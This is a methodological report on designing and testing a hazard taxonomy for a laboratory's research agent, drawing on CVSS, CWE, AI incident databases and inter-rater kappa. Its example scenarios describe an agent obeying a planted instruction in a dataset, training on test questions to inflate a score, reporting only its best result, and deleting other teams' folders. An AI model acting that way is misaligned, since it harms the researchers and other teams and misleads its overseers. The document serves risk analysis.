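Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, sorted the AI risks that British companies mention in their annual reports into ten categories, including cybersecurity, regulation and effects on the workforce. They also asked a language model to invent its own labels for 100 passages about AI risk. It labelled 96 of them and produced 107 different labels, many of which were near-duplicates, such as "AI fraud exposure" and "GenAI fraud risk".

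They merged the labels by hand into eight themes. Six matched existing categories, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close to existing ones, so they concluded that the taxonomy had no major gap for this sample. They also found free labels impractical for tracking risks over time because there were more labels than passages.

The result is mildly reassuring, but it depends on how the labels were merged. Someone else might have treated data governance and model ethics as two missing categories. It would be safer to have two people merge the labels separately, at least one of whom has never seen the taxonomy.

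Four of the ten categories never appeared as themes, so, as Jaworski and Sutton say, the test provides no independent support for them. This is unsurprising for environmental impact and national security, because few companies mention them. But operational and technical failures appeared in 24.2% of all the 2025 reports, more than half of those that mentioned any AI risk, and should have been easy to find in 96 passages. Perhaps the labels for unreliable models were grouped under model ethics or data governance. The test missed a common category that the researchers already knew about, so it could also have missed one that they didn't know about.

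Rare categories are even easier to miss. If a kind of risk makes up a share *p* of all mentions, the chance that a random sample of *n* mentions contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a share of 1% and 96 mentions, that is 0.99⁹⁶, or about 38%. The passages also came from only 30 reports by 15 companies, and relabelling them can't reveal a risk that companies don't disclose.

The laboratory could do its own version by giving its scenarios to two people who haven't seen the categories and asking them to write a few words on what went wrong in each. This might show that the categories don't suit the scenarios, but it would have the same limit, because it can't reveal a hazard for which nobody has written a scenario.

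A label without a matching category also doesn't always mean the taxonomy has a gap. When MITRE compared other organisations' lists of flaws with CWE, it found unmatched items that arguably didn't need a match. Some had nothing to do with security, and others, such as "denial of service", named a consequence rather than a weakness. Similarly, if somebody labels a scenario "lost work", the laboratory doesn't need a new category, because its taxonomy classifies hazards and "lost work" is a harm.

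### Three categories for the research agent

The laboratory could start with three categories for how the agent comes to do something harmful: it follows an instruction planted by an outsider, it pursues the wrong objective, or it makes an error in execution. These categories work better for scenarios than for hazards, because a single hazard can arise in different ways. The entry about deleted files, for example, has one scenario with a planted instruction and another with a full disk, and each needs a different defence. If each scenario gets one category, the category counts add up to the number of scenarios, and a hazard can still have several categories through its scenarios.

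The written rules could look like this:

> The first thing the agent does that breaks a laboratory rule determines the category. If the agent would not have done it without a written instruction from someone outside the laboratory, the category is *instruction planted by an outsider*. A borderline case is an agent that empties a shared folder because the installation notes for some public code tell users to. The author meant no harm, but we ignore motives because the repair is the same. If the agent would have broken the rule without such an instruction, the category depends on whether it would still have done so with correct information and no mistakes. If it would, the category is *wrong objective pursued*, which covers results the researchers did not ask for and side effects they would not accept. A borderline case is an agent that fills the disk and deletes a folder it can see belongs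 to another team, because the researchers wanted their experiments to continue, but not in that way. If it would not, the category is *error in execution*. A borderline case is an agent that overspends because the spending figures arrive once a day. It was not careless, but it would have stopped if it had seen the current figure. The category is *other* if the instruction came from a colleague with no authority over the run, the laboratory has no rule about the behaviour, or a person took the harmful step. Every "other" needs a note: "no match" if we understand the scenario and no category fits, or "not enough information" and what is missing.

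Asking the questions in a fixed order assigns one category to cases that would otherwise fit two. If a planted instruction tells the agent to delete old results and the agent also picks the wrong folder, the case goes under planted instructions because that question comes first. The two kinds of "other" separate vague cases from cases that don't fit any category. MIT's version mixes them, which makes the cases that don't fit hard to find.

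With these rules, some of the laboratory's scenarios would come out as follows:

| Scenario | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset contains an instruction to delete files, and the agent obeys | Instruction planted by an outsider | It would not have deleted them otherwise |
| The agent trains a model on the test questions to raise its score | Wrong objective pursued | Better information would not change what it does |
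| The disk fills up, and the agent deletes a folder without being able to see who owns it | Error in execution | It would have left the folder alone if it had known the owner |
| The agent reports only the best of 400 settings | Other: not enough information | The laboratory has no rule about such summaries |
| Researchers gradually stop checking the agent's results | Other: no match | The agent doesn't break any rule |

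The last row shows a gap in the taxonomy. The three categories cover only what the agent does, so they miss what people do around it. If a researcher's stop command ruined the only copy of a model, that case would also go under "no match". Two such cases are enough for the laboratory to consider a fourth category, for failures of supervision.

The third row depends on a guess about what the agent would do if it knew who owned the folder. The taxonomy doesn't accept the agent's account of itself as evidence, but testers can check the guess by experiment. They can fill the disk on a copy of the cluster, run the agent several times with the owners' names hidden and several times with them visible, and compare what it deletes. If it deletes other teams' folders just as often when it can see the names, the scenario belongs under "wrong objective pursued", and showing the agent who owns each file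 won't protect those teams' models.

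## Test whether different people classify the same case the same way

The laboratory's assignment rules will seem clear to the person who wrote them, who knows what they meant by each word, but everyone else has only the text. Once the research agent is at work, a researcher may classify one accident and the cluster's administrator the next. If they read the rules differently, the count for "wrong objective pursued" could rise just because the administrator was on duty more often.

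Bishop and Bailey explained why competent people can put the same flaw in different classes. To find out how often this happens with its own rules, the laboratory can ask several people, called raters, to classify the same cases independently, then count how often they choose the same category. This count measures inter-rater agreement. The laboratory can run the test before the agent's first unattended run, because the cases can be hazard scenarios instead of incidents.

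### Running the test on scenarios

Forty scenarios are enough to expose a badly worded rule but too few to measure agreement precisely. Whoever writes the rules should not have seen these scenarios while writing, because rules tend to work well on the cases that inspired them. Each category needs a fair number of scenarios, including some borderline ones. A few should be as short and vague as a hurried incident report, since raters will have to work from such reports later.

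The best raters are the people who will classify real incidents, and the worst is whoever wrote the rules. Each rater works alone, using only the written rules. For every scenario they write down the category, the rule that settled it, any missing fact they needed, and how confident they are. The notes beyond the category take perhaps an extra minute per scenario, and without them the laboratory would know that two raters disagreed but not why.

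Giving each rater about ten of the same scenarios again a few weeks later, mixed with new ones, is also useful because raters who don't classify a case the same way twice can't be expected to agree with each other.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose raters A and B classify 40 scenarios and neither uses "other", which keeps the table small. In a real test, "other" should have its own row and column, because leaving out the scenarios that fit no category would make the rules look better than they are.

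| | B: planted instruction | B: wrong objective | B: error in execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: planted instruction** | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| **A: wrong objective** | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| **A: error in execution** | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | 16 | 16 | 8 | 40 |

The raters agree on the 14 + 9 + 5 = 28 scenarios along the diagonal, so observed agreement is 28/40 = 0.70. They would have agreed on some of these by chance. A chose "planted instruction" for 50% of the scenarios, and B chose it for 40%. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both have chosen it for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the scenarios. The same calculation gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for "wrong objective" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for "error in execution", so agreement expected by chance is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.36.

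Cohen's kappa is the raters' agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are conventions, and the laboratory should care more about the consequences of disagreement. With this result, three scenarios in ten would go into different categories depending on who classified them, and each category leads to a different repair.

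Forty scenarios leave a lot of uncertainty. A rough 95% interval is

κ ± 1.96 × √(observed × (1 − observed) / *n*) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0.53 ± 0.22, or 0.31 to 0.75. The rules could be fairly poor or fairly good. Four times as many scenarios would halve the width of the interval, but would still say nothing about how two other raters would have done.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose A and B both put 36 of 40 scenarios under "planted instruction". Of the remaining four, A puts two under "wrong objective" and B puts the other two there, with the rest going under "planted instruction". They agree 90% of the time, but because both use one label almost always, they would be expected to agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is −0.05. The laboratory therefore needs scenarios from every category and should publish the whole table alongside the kappa.

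### How consistently professionals score severity

CVSS is a good test of written rules because thousands of people use it and its designers meant the score to be the same whoever does the scoring. A person answers eight questions, called metrics, and a formula turns the answers into the score. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four vulnerabilities each. They focused on three metrics that experienced users had told them caused arguments, so their results probably show CVSS at its least consistent.

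The CVSS metric Scope records whether an attack can affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. Wunder and colleagues examined Scope for five vulnerabilities, and on each one about 60% of people answered no and 40% yes. Agreement was below 0.1 on all five by Finn's coefficient, where 0 means that the answers vary as much as random ones and 1 means that everyone gave the same answer. One participant said that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses", and a 60–40 split is very close to that. The next version of CVSS dropped the metric.

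Another metric, User Interaction, records whether an attack needs somebody other than the attacker to do something. In stored cross-site scripting, the harmful code sits on a web page and runs whenever anyone visits. In the official examples, visiting the page counts as user interaction, but only 58% of the participants gave that answer. Many people didn't know the rule, which calls for a different remedy from a rule that nobody can understand.

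Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, along with two new ones. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to a different severity band, such as "medium" instead of "high", which is a lot for the same person reading the same description. The share of participants who changed the band of at least one repeated vulnerability was higher, at 68%, because each participant had two ratings that could change.

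Wunder and colleagues found that neither years of experience with CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of its documentation made a detectable difference to how often people gave the official answer. People who could answer factual questions about the documentation did better, as did those who used it while scoring. This doesn't prove that reading the rules improves scoring, since careful people may be more likely both to read the rules and to score well. Everything they measured about the participants explained only about 12% of the variation. An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues, which included students, did find that experience helped.

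The laboratory should at least not assume that senior staff can skip the rules. About 30% of Wunder and colleagues' participants had never read the CVSS documentation, which is split across three documents, but 77% used an online calculator. People evidently read what is in front of them when they score, so the laboratory should put its definitions and borderline cases on the classification form, next to the boxes that people tick.

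### When two organisations score the same flaw

Many vulnerabilities have two public CVSS scores, one from NIST's database, the NVD, and one from the organisation that registered the vulnerability, usually the software's vendor. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared about 44,000 such pairs and found that the two scores differed in 61% of them. They then asked the NVD, six of the other organisations and seven more experts to explain some examples.

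In some cases, the scores differed but both were correct. A company that distributes Linux may switch on a security feature by default that makes a flaw harder to exploit. Its lower score is right for its customers, and the NVD's higher score is right for people who run the software without that feature. Two raters at the laboratory could disagree for the same reason if one pictured the agent with last month's permissions and the other with this month's, so each scenario should state which permissions apply.

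Other disagreements came from missing information. Microsoft had 207 groups of vulnerabilities with identical descriptions but different scores. When Zhang and colleagues also required the type of weakness and the affected product to match, only 75 such groups remained. *The Flaw Within*, a 2023 study, had found a similar problem inside the NVD, where 12,866 entries had the same or similar descriptions but very different scores. A second rater who has only the description may be unable to reproduce the first rater's answer, however good the rules are.

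The two sets of scores seem to have moved closer since early 2025, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculated, for each organisation, how many of the eight metrics typically differed from the NVD's. The share of organisations with at least one difference fell from 48% to 16%. This calculation counts a missing NVD score as agreement, because many users take whatever score they find. Counting only vulnerabilities that both sides had scored raises the older figure from 48% to 73%. According to Greenbone, a security company, NIST plans to do much less routine scoring, so agreement calculated with missing scores could keep rising even if nobody's judgement changes. The laboratory should leave cases that only one person classified out of its own agreement calculation.

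### A language model relabels the catalogue

The disputes over CVSS are about how bad a flaw is, but agreement on what kind of flaw it is matters more for a taxonomy. Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the descriptions of 244,866 vulnerabilities that already had CWE labels in the NVD and choose a label for each from 205 weaknesses. The model chose exactly the same label as the NVD for 73.1% of them, or 84.5% if a parent and its child in the CWE hierarchy count as a match.

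So more than two fifths of the disagreements were about level of abstraction. For example, the database might have the general entry for memory errors (119) where the model chose the entry for an overflow in one particular area of memory (121). A rule about how specific to be would remove many of these disagreements, and would be much easier to write than one that separated two similar weaknesses.

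Mosievskiy reviewed 100 randomly chosen disagreements between the model and the database, and judged the model clearly more accurate in 72 and the database in three. The other 25 were ambiguous, or both labels were acceptable. This suggests that the model was a better rater than the database's many contributors, who often defaulted to vague entries. But Mosievskiy was the only reviewer, is not a CWE specialist, and could see the model's reasons while judging. A fairer review would have hidden which label came from the model.

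The whole exercise, including another 74,000 vulnerabilities that had no label, cost about $395. At that price, the laboratory could have a model reclassify every scenario whenever someone changes a rule and see which ones change category.

### Evidence from AI incidents

Classifying AI incidents is harder than classifying software flaws, because there is often no code to inspect and the facts come from the press. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied its harm taxonomy to cases in the AI Incident Database. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and a random selection got a further quality check. CSET classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Careful double classification takes a lot of staff time, which is a reason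 to do it on a sample.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) reports that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones such as death. In one case, a Scottish football club used an AI camera to follow the ball, but the camera kept following a referee's bald head instead. Some people would classify the harm as disappointment for the fans, and others as emotional distress for the referee.

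CSET had also wanted to separate harms that had occurred from harms that might occur. This worked for physical injuries and financial losses. For intangible harms, the distinction was less clear and the reports often lacked the necessary detail, so CSET kept it only for tangible harms. Hoffmann and Frase recommend repeating this process of applying the definitions to real cases, assessing the results and refining. The laboratory may also have to give up a distinction, and it is better to do so before people have spent a year filling in the field.

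MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports figures for agreement from only ten incidents. The tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the same database. To compare the model with people, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of the incidents and classified them independently. For ratings with a natural order, the study used weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between 1 and 4 much more than one between 2 and 3. Kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

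The first figure is based on 100 ratings, because the reviewers rated ten types of harm for each incident. The second is based on only ten, so one changed answer could change it a lot. Still, 0.31 is low for two experts who had the same reports and written instructions. Anyone who uses severity ratings of AI incidents to set priorities should know how many people produced them.

The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on one answer for each rating. MIT's staff compared eight language models' answers with these, and half of the models did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels. The staff had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on every classification.

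This result is weaker than it looks. The staff tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, though the MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to check the results on cases it has set aside. The comparison also favours the models. Mistakes by either person lower the agreement between two people, but each model was compared with answers that two people had already corrected together. A fairer baseline would be how well each reviewer's first answers matched the agreed ones.

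Agreement can be higher with simpler categories and more preparation. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four people sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act by whether they mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, imposed a process or called for a document. The raters practised on 21 of the requirements, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the instructions until kappa passed 0.61. They then classified all 87, reaching a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.69.

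The raters had already practised on and discussed about a quarter of those 87 requirements, so agreement on new material was probably somewhat lower. Agreement also varied by category, with a kappa of 0.73 for documents, which are easy to recognise, and 0.61 for AI-specific risks, the subject of the study. An overall figure can hide weak agreement in the category that matters most.

### What agreement does not prove

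Raters can agree on a classification that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2019 flaw in runC, a program that runs other software inside isolated "containers". The NVD and two Linux companies, Red Hat and Canonical, rated the privileges an attacker needs as "none", and a third company rated them "low". Two analysts who had carried out the attack rated them "high", because it had required administrator rights inside the container. They tried it on only one system, so they may be wrong, but counting the ratings would not have shown that the majority answer was in doubt.

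Raters with similar training are more likely to make the same mistake. Schnitzer and colleagues used four raters from AI engineering or research, all working for the same institution, and point out that the raters' agreement shows only that people can apply the instructions reproducibly. A lawyer might have read the same requirements differently and been right.

The problem is worse with language models. In MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time when it classified the same incident repeatedly. If the laboratory treated two runs of one model as two raters, it would get excellent agreement without learning anything about its rules. A model can also pick up the habits of whoever labelled its training data. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a model that predicts CVSS answers from descriptions and tested it on scores from different organisations. Its accuracy on the User Interaction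 metric fell by about 40% on scores from Wordfence, a company that often disagreed with the NVD about that metric.

A language model is still useful as an extra rater, mainly for finding scenarios that people should look at again. This rater should not be the model that runs the research agent, because the taxonomy excludes the agent's own account of what it did.

Vague categories also raise agreement, and putting every scenario in a single category would make it perfect. If the laboratory merged "wrong objective pursued" and "error in execution" into one category called "the agent's own fault", A and B would agree on 32 of their 40 scenarios instead of 28, and kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.60. But they wouldn't understand the scenarios any better, and the laboratory could no longer tell whether showing the agent who owns each folder would protect other teams' files.

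Merging categories is sometimes unavoidable. In *A Systematic Analysis of Debated Vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database*, Elder and Williams used 75 labels for what people argued about when they disputed whether something was a vulnerability. They measured agreement on five broad themes instead, because some labels would appear only once or never. This is sensible, provided that readers don't take agreement on the themes as evidence of agreement on the 75 labels.

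Like a vague category, an "unclear" option can let two raters agree on a case that neither can classify. The AI Incident Database lists 100 incidents under an early version of CSET's taxonomy, and 44 of them are marked "unclear/unknown" for whether harm occurred or nearly occurred. The laboratory should therefore calculate kappa a second time without the scenarios that both raters marked "not enough information".

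Dropping the disputed cases can also make results look better than they will be in use, because a taxonomy's users will have to classify difficult cases too. Mosievskiy, who dropped them to test a small classifier, warns that cases on which two labellers agree are easier than average. The classifier scored 87.4% on vulnerabilities where the database and Sonnet had agreed, but 75.6% on an outside test that included the difficult ones. Part of that gap arose because the outside test tended to use more general labels.

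For some scenarios, the laboratory can test whether the raters' classification is correct. Suppose both raters chose "error in execution" for a deleted folder, but tests showed that the agent deletes other teams' folders even when it can see the owners' names. If the laboratory had relied on the raters' agreement, it would have chosen a useless repair.

### Finding the faulty rule

You can identify which rule to change from the table of answers and the raters' notes, but not from a kappa of 0.53. The best place to start is the direction of the disagreements.

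NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) is a good model for this test. It compares GitHub's and the NVD's answers on each metric for 40 vulnerabilities and gives a short reason for every mismatch. The two match on 262 of 320 answers, or 81.9%. Of the 58 mismatches, 19 concern Attack Complexity, the metric for whether an attack depends on conditions that the attacker can't control. In all 19, GitHub answered "high" and the NVD answered "low", each time explaining that its analysts had found no such condition.

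The disagreements all go the same way, which chance errors would not do. GitHub's staff either know about conditions that don't appear in the public description or have a lower standard for "high". More general training would not fix either problem. Asking GitHub to name the condition whenever it answers "high" would probably settle most of these cases and show which explanation is right.

The ten mismatches on Scope, by contrast, went in both directions. In seven, GitHub answered that the scope changes and the NVD answered that it doesn't, and in three the answers were reversed. Disagreement in both directions makes it more likely that the question itself is hard to answer.

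With more than two raters, the laboratory can also see whether one person accounts for the disagreement. In Schnitzer and colleagues' study, agreement between pairs of raters on AI-specific risks ranged from 0.46 to 0.77, and the two lowest figures both involved rater 2. That person may have misunderstood the category or noticed something the others missed, so somebody should ask why they disagreed before correcting them.

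The laboratory could use these patterns as a guide:

| Pattern in the answers | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreements are between the same two categories, in one direction | The raters read one rule differently | Rewrite that rule and add a borderline case |
| Disagreements between two categories go both ways | Raters can't answer the question that separates them | Ask something easier to observe, or merge the categories |
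| One rater disagrees with everyone else | That rater reads a rule differently or knows something relevant | Ask them how they decided |
| Several raters ask for the same missing fact | The scenario leaves it out, and the incident form probably will too | Add a field to the form and the logs |
| Raters change their own answers after a few weeks | The rule relies on a general impression | Replace it with yes-or-no questions |
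| Raters choose the category first and find reasons later | They are aiming for a particular result | Ask the questions before showing which category they lead to |

In the last pattern, people decide on a result first and then choose the answers that produce it. This is easy to miss because it can produce good agreement. One of Wunder and colleagues' participants thought a missing security setting deserved a low score, and admitted in a comment to lowering the score by answering that an attacker would need physical access to the machine. At the laboratory, someone who believes the agent is basically well behaved might look for a way to call every accident an error in execution.

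In A and B's table, five of the 12 disagreements are in the cell where A chose "planted instruction" and B chose "wrong objective". Only one scenario went the other way. In all five, the agent does something harmful after reading advice that wasn't aimed at it. For example, it reads a blog post whose author raised a model's score by training it on the test questions, and does the same. A noted that the agent would not have done this without the post. B reasoned that the post contains no instruction, so the agent must have been pursuing the wrong objective. Both readings are reasonable because the rules don't define "instruction".

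The laboratory could add a definition:

> An instruction is any text from outside the laboratory that proposes an action, including advice and worked examples. It counts even if the author did not write it for the agent.

This definition puts the five scenarios in "planted instruction" because they call for the same defence as a hostile instruction. In both cases, the agent should not act on outside text without a check. If B had accepted the definition and changed nothing else, the raters would have agreed on 33 of the 40 scenarios. Chance agreement would have been 0.385, and kappa would have been (0.825 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) = 0.72.

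That figure is an optimistic forecast, because the laboratory wrote the definition to settle those five cases. The definition might also lead raters to disagree about some of the nine scenarios that both had put under "wrong objective", because the agent reads papers all day and a rater could now trace almost anything it does to some outside text.

The laboratory therefore needs another 40 scenarios that nobody has discussed, several of them involving outside advice, and preferably two new raters, since A and B now know what the definition is for. It should also keep the original answers to the first 40, because a single rater may have noticed a hazard that the others missed. When drawing up their list of risks, Schnitzer and colleagues used 17 requirements that at least one rater had linked to an AI-specific risk, even though the vote had put them elsewhere. If kappa on the new scenarios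 falls back towards 0.53, the definition has settled five cases without making the boundary clearer, and the laboratory should look for a different question to separate the two categories.

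## Revise the taxonomy as evidence arrives

Suppose the new definition of "instruction" passes its test on fresh scenarios and the laboratory adopts it. The five scenarios about outside advice now all belong under "planted instruction". The count for that category will be higher this month than last month, even though the agent has done nothing new. The laboratory needs a way to revise the taxonomy and still compare cases from before and after the change.

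### When to revise

Most discoveries don't require new categories. If testers get the agent to delete another team's file, the entry for that hazard moves up the evidence scale and everything else stays the same.

| What happens | What to change | Can people still compare old and new counts? |
|---|---|---|
| A test produces a listed hazard | The entry's evidence level | Yes |
| The condition behind a hazard is gone | Close the entry, with the date and the reason | Yes |
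| Someone thinks of a hazard that isn't listed | Add an entry | Yes, but nobody was looking for earlier cases |
| Raters keep confusing two categories | Rewrite the rule or merge the categories | Only after reclassifying the old cases in both |
| Several "no match" cases resemble each other | Add a category | Only after reclassifying the old cases |

It is best to set thresholds for the last two rows in advance, such as two similar "no match" cases or a kappa below 0.6. Otherwise, someone who dislikes a rising count can find a reason to redefine it.

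People often force a case that fits no category into one anyway, which hides the poor fit. FAU's *Consistency of CVSS*, a summary by the German university group that surveyed CVSS users, describes how participants scored a missing security setting. The setting makes some attacks harder, but its absence isn't a vulnerability, so the correct severity was "none". Only 7.1% of participants chose that. The laboratory should therefore also review cases that raters classified with low confidence, since "other" may stay almost empty while cases that belong there are put in other categories.

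A crowded "other" category can also go unattended for years. Şimşek, Xia and colleagues examined more than 280,000 vulnerabilities in NIST's database, the NVD, for *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*. In December 2024, 10.8% were labelled "other", 10% were labelled "no information" and 18.4% had no label. The NVD's analysts choose from CWE's short list for vulnerability databases, so they may use "other" when the right CWE entry exists but isn't on that list. The short list dates from 2016, and according to Şimşek and colleagues nobody had updated it since 2019.

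### How CVSS replaced a disputed question

CVSS 4.0 dropped Scope, the yes-or-no question that Wunder and colleagues found people answering almost at random. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, explains in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that analysts now rate the damage to the vulnerable system separately from the damage to any other system the attack reaches. For a flaw that lets an attacker out of an isolated container, they would rate the damage to the container software and then the damage to the machine underneath. Analysts still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

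FIRST changed two other questions that had caused trouble. It split Attack Complexity into one question about defences the attacker has to get past and another about conditions that must already be present. It also gave User Interaction three answers instead of two, so that "passive" now covers limited, involuntary actions and "active" covers specific, conscious ones. Visiting an infected web page would presumably count as passive.

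It is still unclear whether people agree more as a result. FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024) invited people to score vulnerabilities with the new version, but there seems to be no published comparison of the two versions.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight people answered the 11 basic CVSS 4.0 questions, plus ten about AI, for each of 25 threats. A formula turned their answers into severity bands, and pairs of raters agreed on the band 92.3% of the time. That is high, but it isn't corrected for chance, and two people can answer several questions differently and still get the same band. Nobody scored the same threats with the old version, so the study can't show an improvement.

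Comparing public scores from before and after the new version wouldn't settle it either, because scores can shift without a change of version. Zhang and colleagues studied only version 3.1 and found that organisations' scores had moved closer to the NVD's after January 2025. Better descriptions may be part of the reason, since the share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. A fair test would have the same people score the same flaws with both versions, in random order.

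The new questions have needed explaining too. According to Zhang and colleagues, the group that maintains CVSS spent several meetings clarifying User Interaction after version 4.0 came out, and revised its guidance. In a forum post, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a developer had trouble with the questions that replaced Scope. The guide counts a visitor's browser as another system that cross-site scripting can harm, but the developer couldn't see how the attack would harm the browser. This is only one developer, but people had the same boundary problem with Scope.

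### Keeping "high" meaning high

FIRST also wanted "high" to mean roughly the same in version 4.0 as it had before. The new questions allow about 15 million combinations of answers, so the maintainers sorted these into 270 groups and asked experts to compare pairs of groups by severity. They turned the comparisons into a ranking with the method that chess organisations use for players. Then they asked members to mark where "medium", "high" and "critical" should begin, so that the bands would match version 3. Five of the more than 30 members did so, and the maintainers averaged their answers.

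This keeps the bands roughly aligned, but individual scores still move. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page on a Luxembourg security centre's site, lists two prompt injection flaws from November 2026 that have scores under both versions:

| Product | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasonix | 6.3 (medium) | 5.3 (medium) |
| OpsTree REMS | 4.3 (medium) | 5.3 (medium) |

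The first flaw scores as worse than the second under version 3.1, and the two score the same under version 4.0. Both records keep both scores, so a reader can tell that the flaws didn't change. Someone who had only the old score for one and the new score for the other would be misled.

A change in the totals after a revision may also reflect who adopted the new version first. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that severities under version 4.0 seemed to have shifted. It found that one organisation, VulDB, had published 49% of the vulnerabilities with a version 4.0 score. VulDB consistently answered that no other system would be damaged, which lowered nearly all its scores. Without VulDB, the distribution looked much more like that of the older versions.

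### How CWE adds and rearranges entries

CWE added prompt injection to its catalogue without renumbering existing entries. According to the entry's history, as reproduced by CIRCL, outsiders proposed it in March and August 2023, an employee of the security company Praetorian submitted a version in June 2024, and CWE's working group on AI gave feedback that September. MITRE then published it as CWE-1427 in version 4.16. This took at least a year and a half, which is too slow for a laboratory with only a few weeks, though MITRE has many more users to consider.

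Weakness 1427 sits under an older and more general entry, command injection (77), so anyone who counts 77 together with everything below it can compare totals from before and after 2024. MITRE has since edited 1427 in four versions without changing its number, and the entry's history gives the date of each edit and the fields that changed.

The guidance also warns that CWE-1427 may be the wrong label when the real mistake was trusting text from a third party. That warning applies to the instruction planted in the research agent's dataset. The DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw has two labels, CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. An analyst who looked only at the prompt injection label would miss the second place to fix the flaw.

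MITRE built its guide to AI weaknesses as a view that rearranges existing entries for a new set of readers, so no analyst had to relabel anything. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) records that CWE version 4.20, which introduced the view in April 2026, contained no new weaknesses. The CWE program says it will probably update the view often, which is safe because nobody is allowed to use a view as a label.

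Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, was more disruptive. MITRE renamed "categories" as "groupings" because people had long confused categories with classes, which are one level of actual weaknesses. It added fields for the main subject of each weakness and for the stages of an AI system's development, such as training. It also added 16 weaknesses and withdrew three. MITRE counts major changes to 1,179 of the catalogue's 1,477 entries, though many of these presumably come from the new format.

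Software that reads the catalogue automatically could fail on the new format, so MITRE published a draft with sample data in September and a list of every change at release. On the day of the release, it also issued version 4.21, which has the new content in the old format, though some of the new detail appears only as notes. Keeping two editions is extra work, but it lets users switch when they are ready.

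Outsiders can also see proposed changes before they take effect. MITRE's *News & Events* (2025) announced a public repository where anyone can read and comment on proposed entries. The laboratory could similarly put proposed rules in a shared document, so that the administrator sees each one before having to apply it.

### Old labels rarely correct themselves

Changing a catalogue does not update the records that already use it. In 2019, MITRE began marking some CWE entries as prohibited or discouraged for labelling vulnerabilities. Analysts had used those entries for years, so many existing labels became invalid.

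Şimşek and colleagues compared the NVD in August 2021 with the NVD in December 2024. In August 2021, 10,026 vulnerabilities had prohibited labels. By December 2024, the NVD had replaced only 502 of these labels (5%) with valid ones. The results for discouraged labels were little better. The NVD changed 1,591 of them, but replaced 877 of those with another invalid label. Including those with no label, 55% of all vulnerabilities in the database lacked a valid one.

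Most corrections that reached a valid label were small. About 60% moved the label at most two steps in CWE's hierarchy, and more than 90% kept it in the same branch. A common change was from the general entry for memory errors (119) to the one for writing outside a block of memory (787). Most of these corrections would therefore change the totals for single entries but not for whole branches. But the NVD had corrected so few labels that these may have been the easy ones.

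Şimşek and colleagues also built a program that predicts the right label from the links between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and affected products. For prohibited labels, its first suggestion matched the NVD's eventual choice in 52% of cases, and one of its first ten matched in 65%. The researchers treat the NVD's later choice as correct, which it may not always be. For 7% of cases, the program found nothing even in the right branch. In all of these, the old category had no members on the NVD's short list, so the program had no links to follow. Whoever retires a category should record where its cases belong.

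### Linking old categories to new ones

To keep old records usable as the taxonomy changes, the laboratory can give each hazard a permanent number and not reuse it after closing the entry. For each classified case, it can record which version of the rules the rater used. Version 1.0 becomes 1.1 if a change leaves old counts comparable with new ones, and 2.0 if it doesn't. The laboratory can also keep the original description of each case, because a rater can't reclassify a case from its label alone.

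Suppose the raters had put 30 cases under "planted instruction" and 40 under "wrong objective" in the first six months, using version 1.0. After the new definition arrives as version 2.0, someone who can't see the old labels reclassifies all 70:

| | Version 2.0: planted instruction | Version 2.0: wrong objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0: planted instruction** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Version 1.0: wrong objective** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
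| **Total** | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In the next six months, raters put 42 cases under "planted instruction". That is only 5% more than the reclassified count of 40, but if the laboratory compared it with the original count of 30, it would see a 40% rise and might spend a week looking for the cause.

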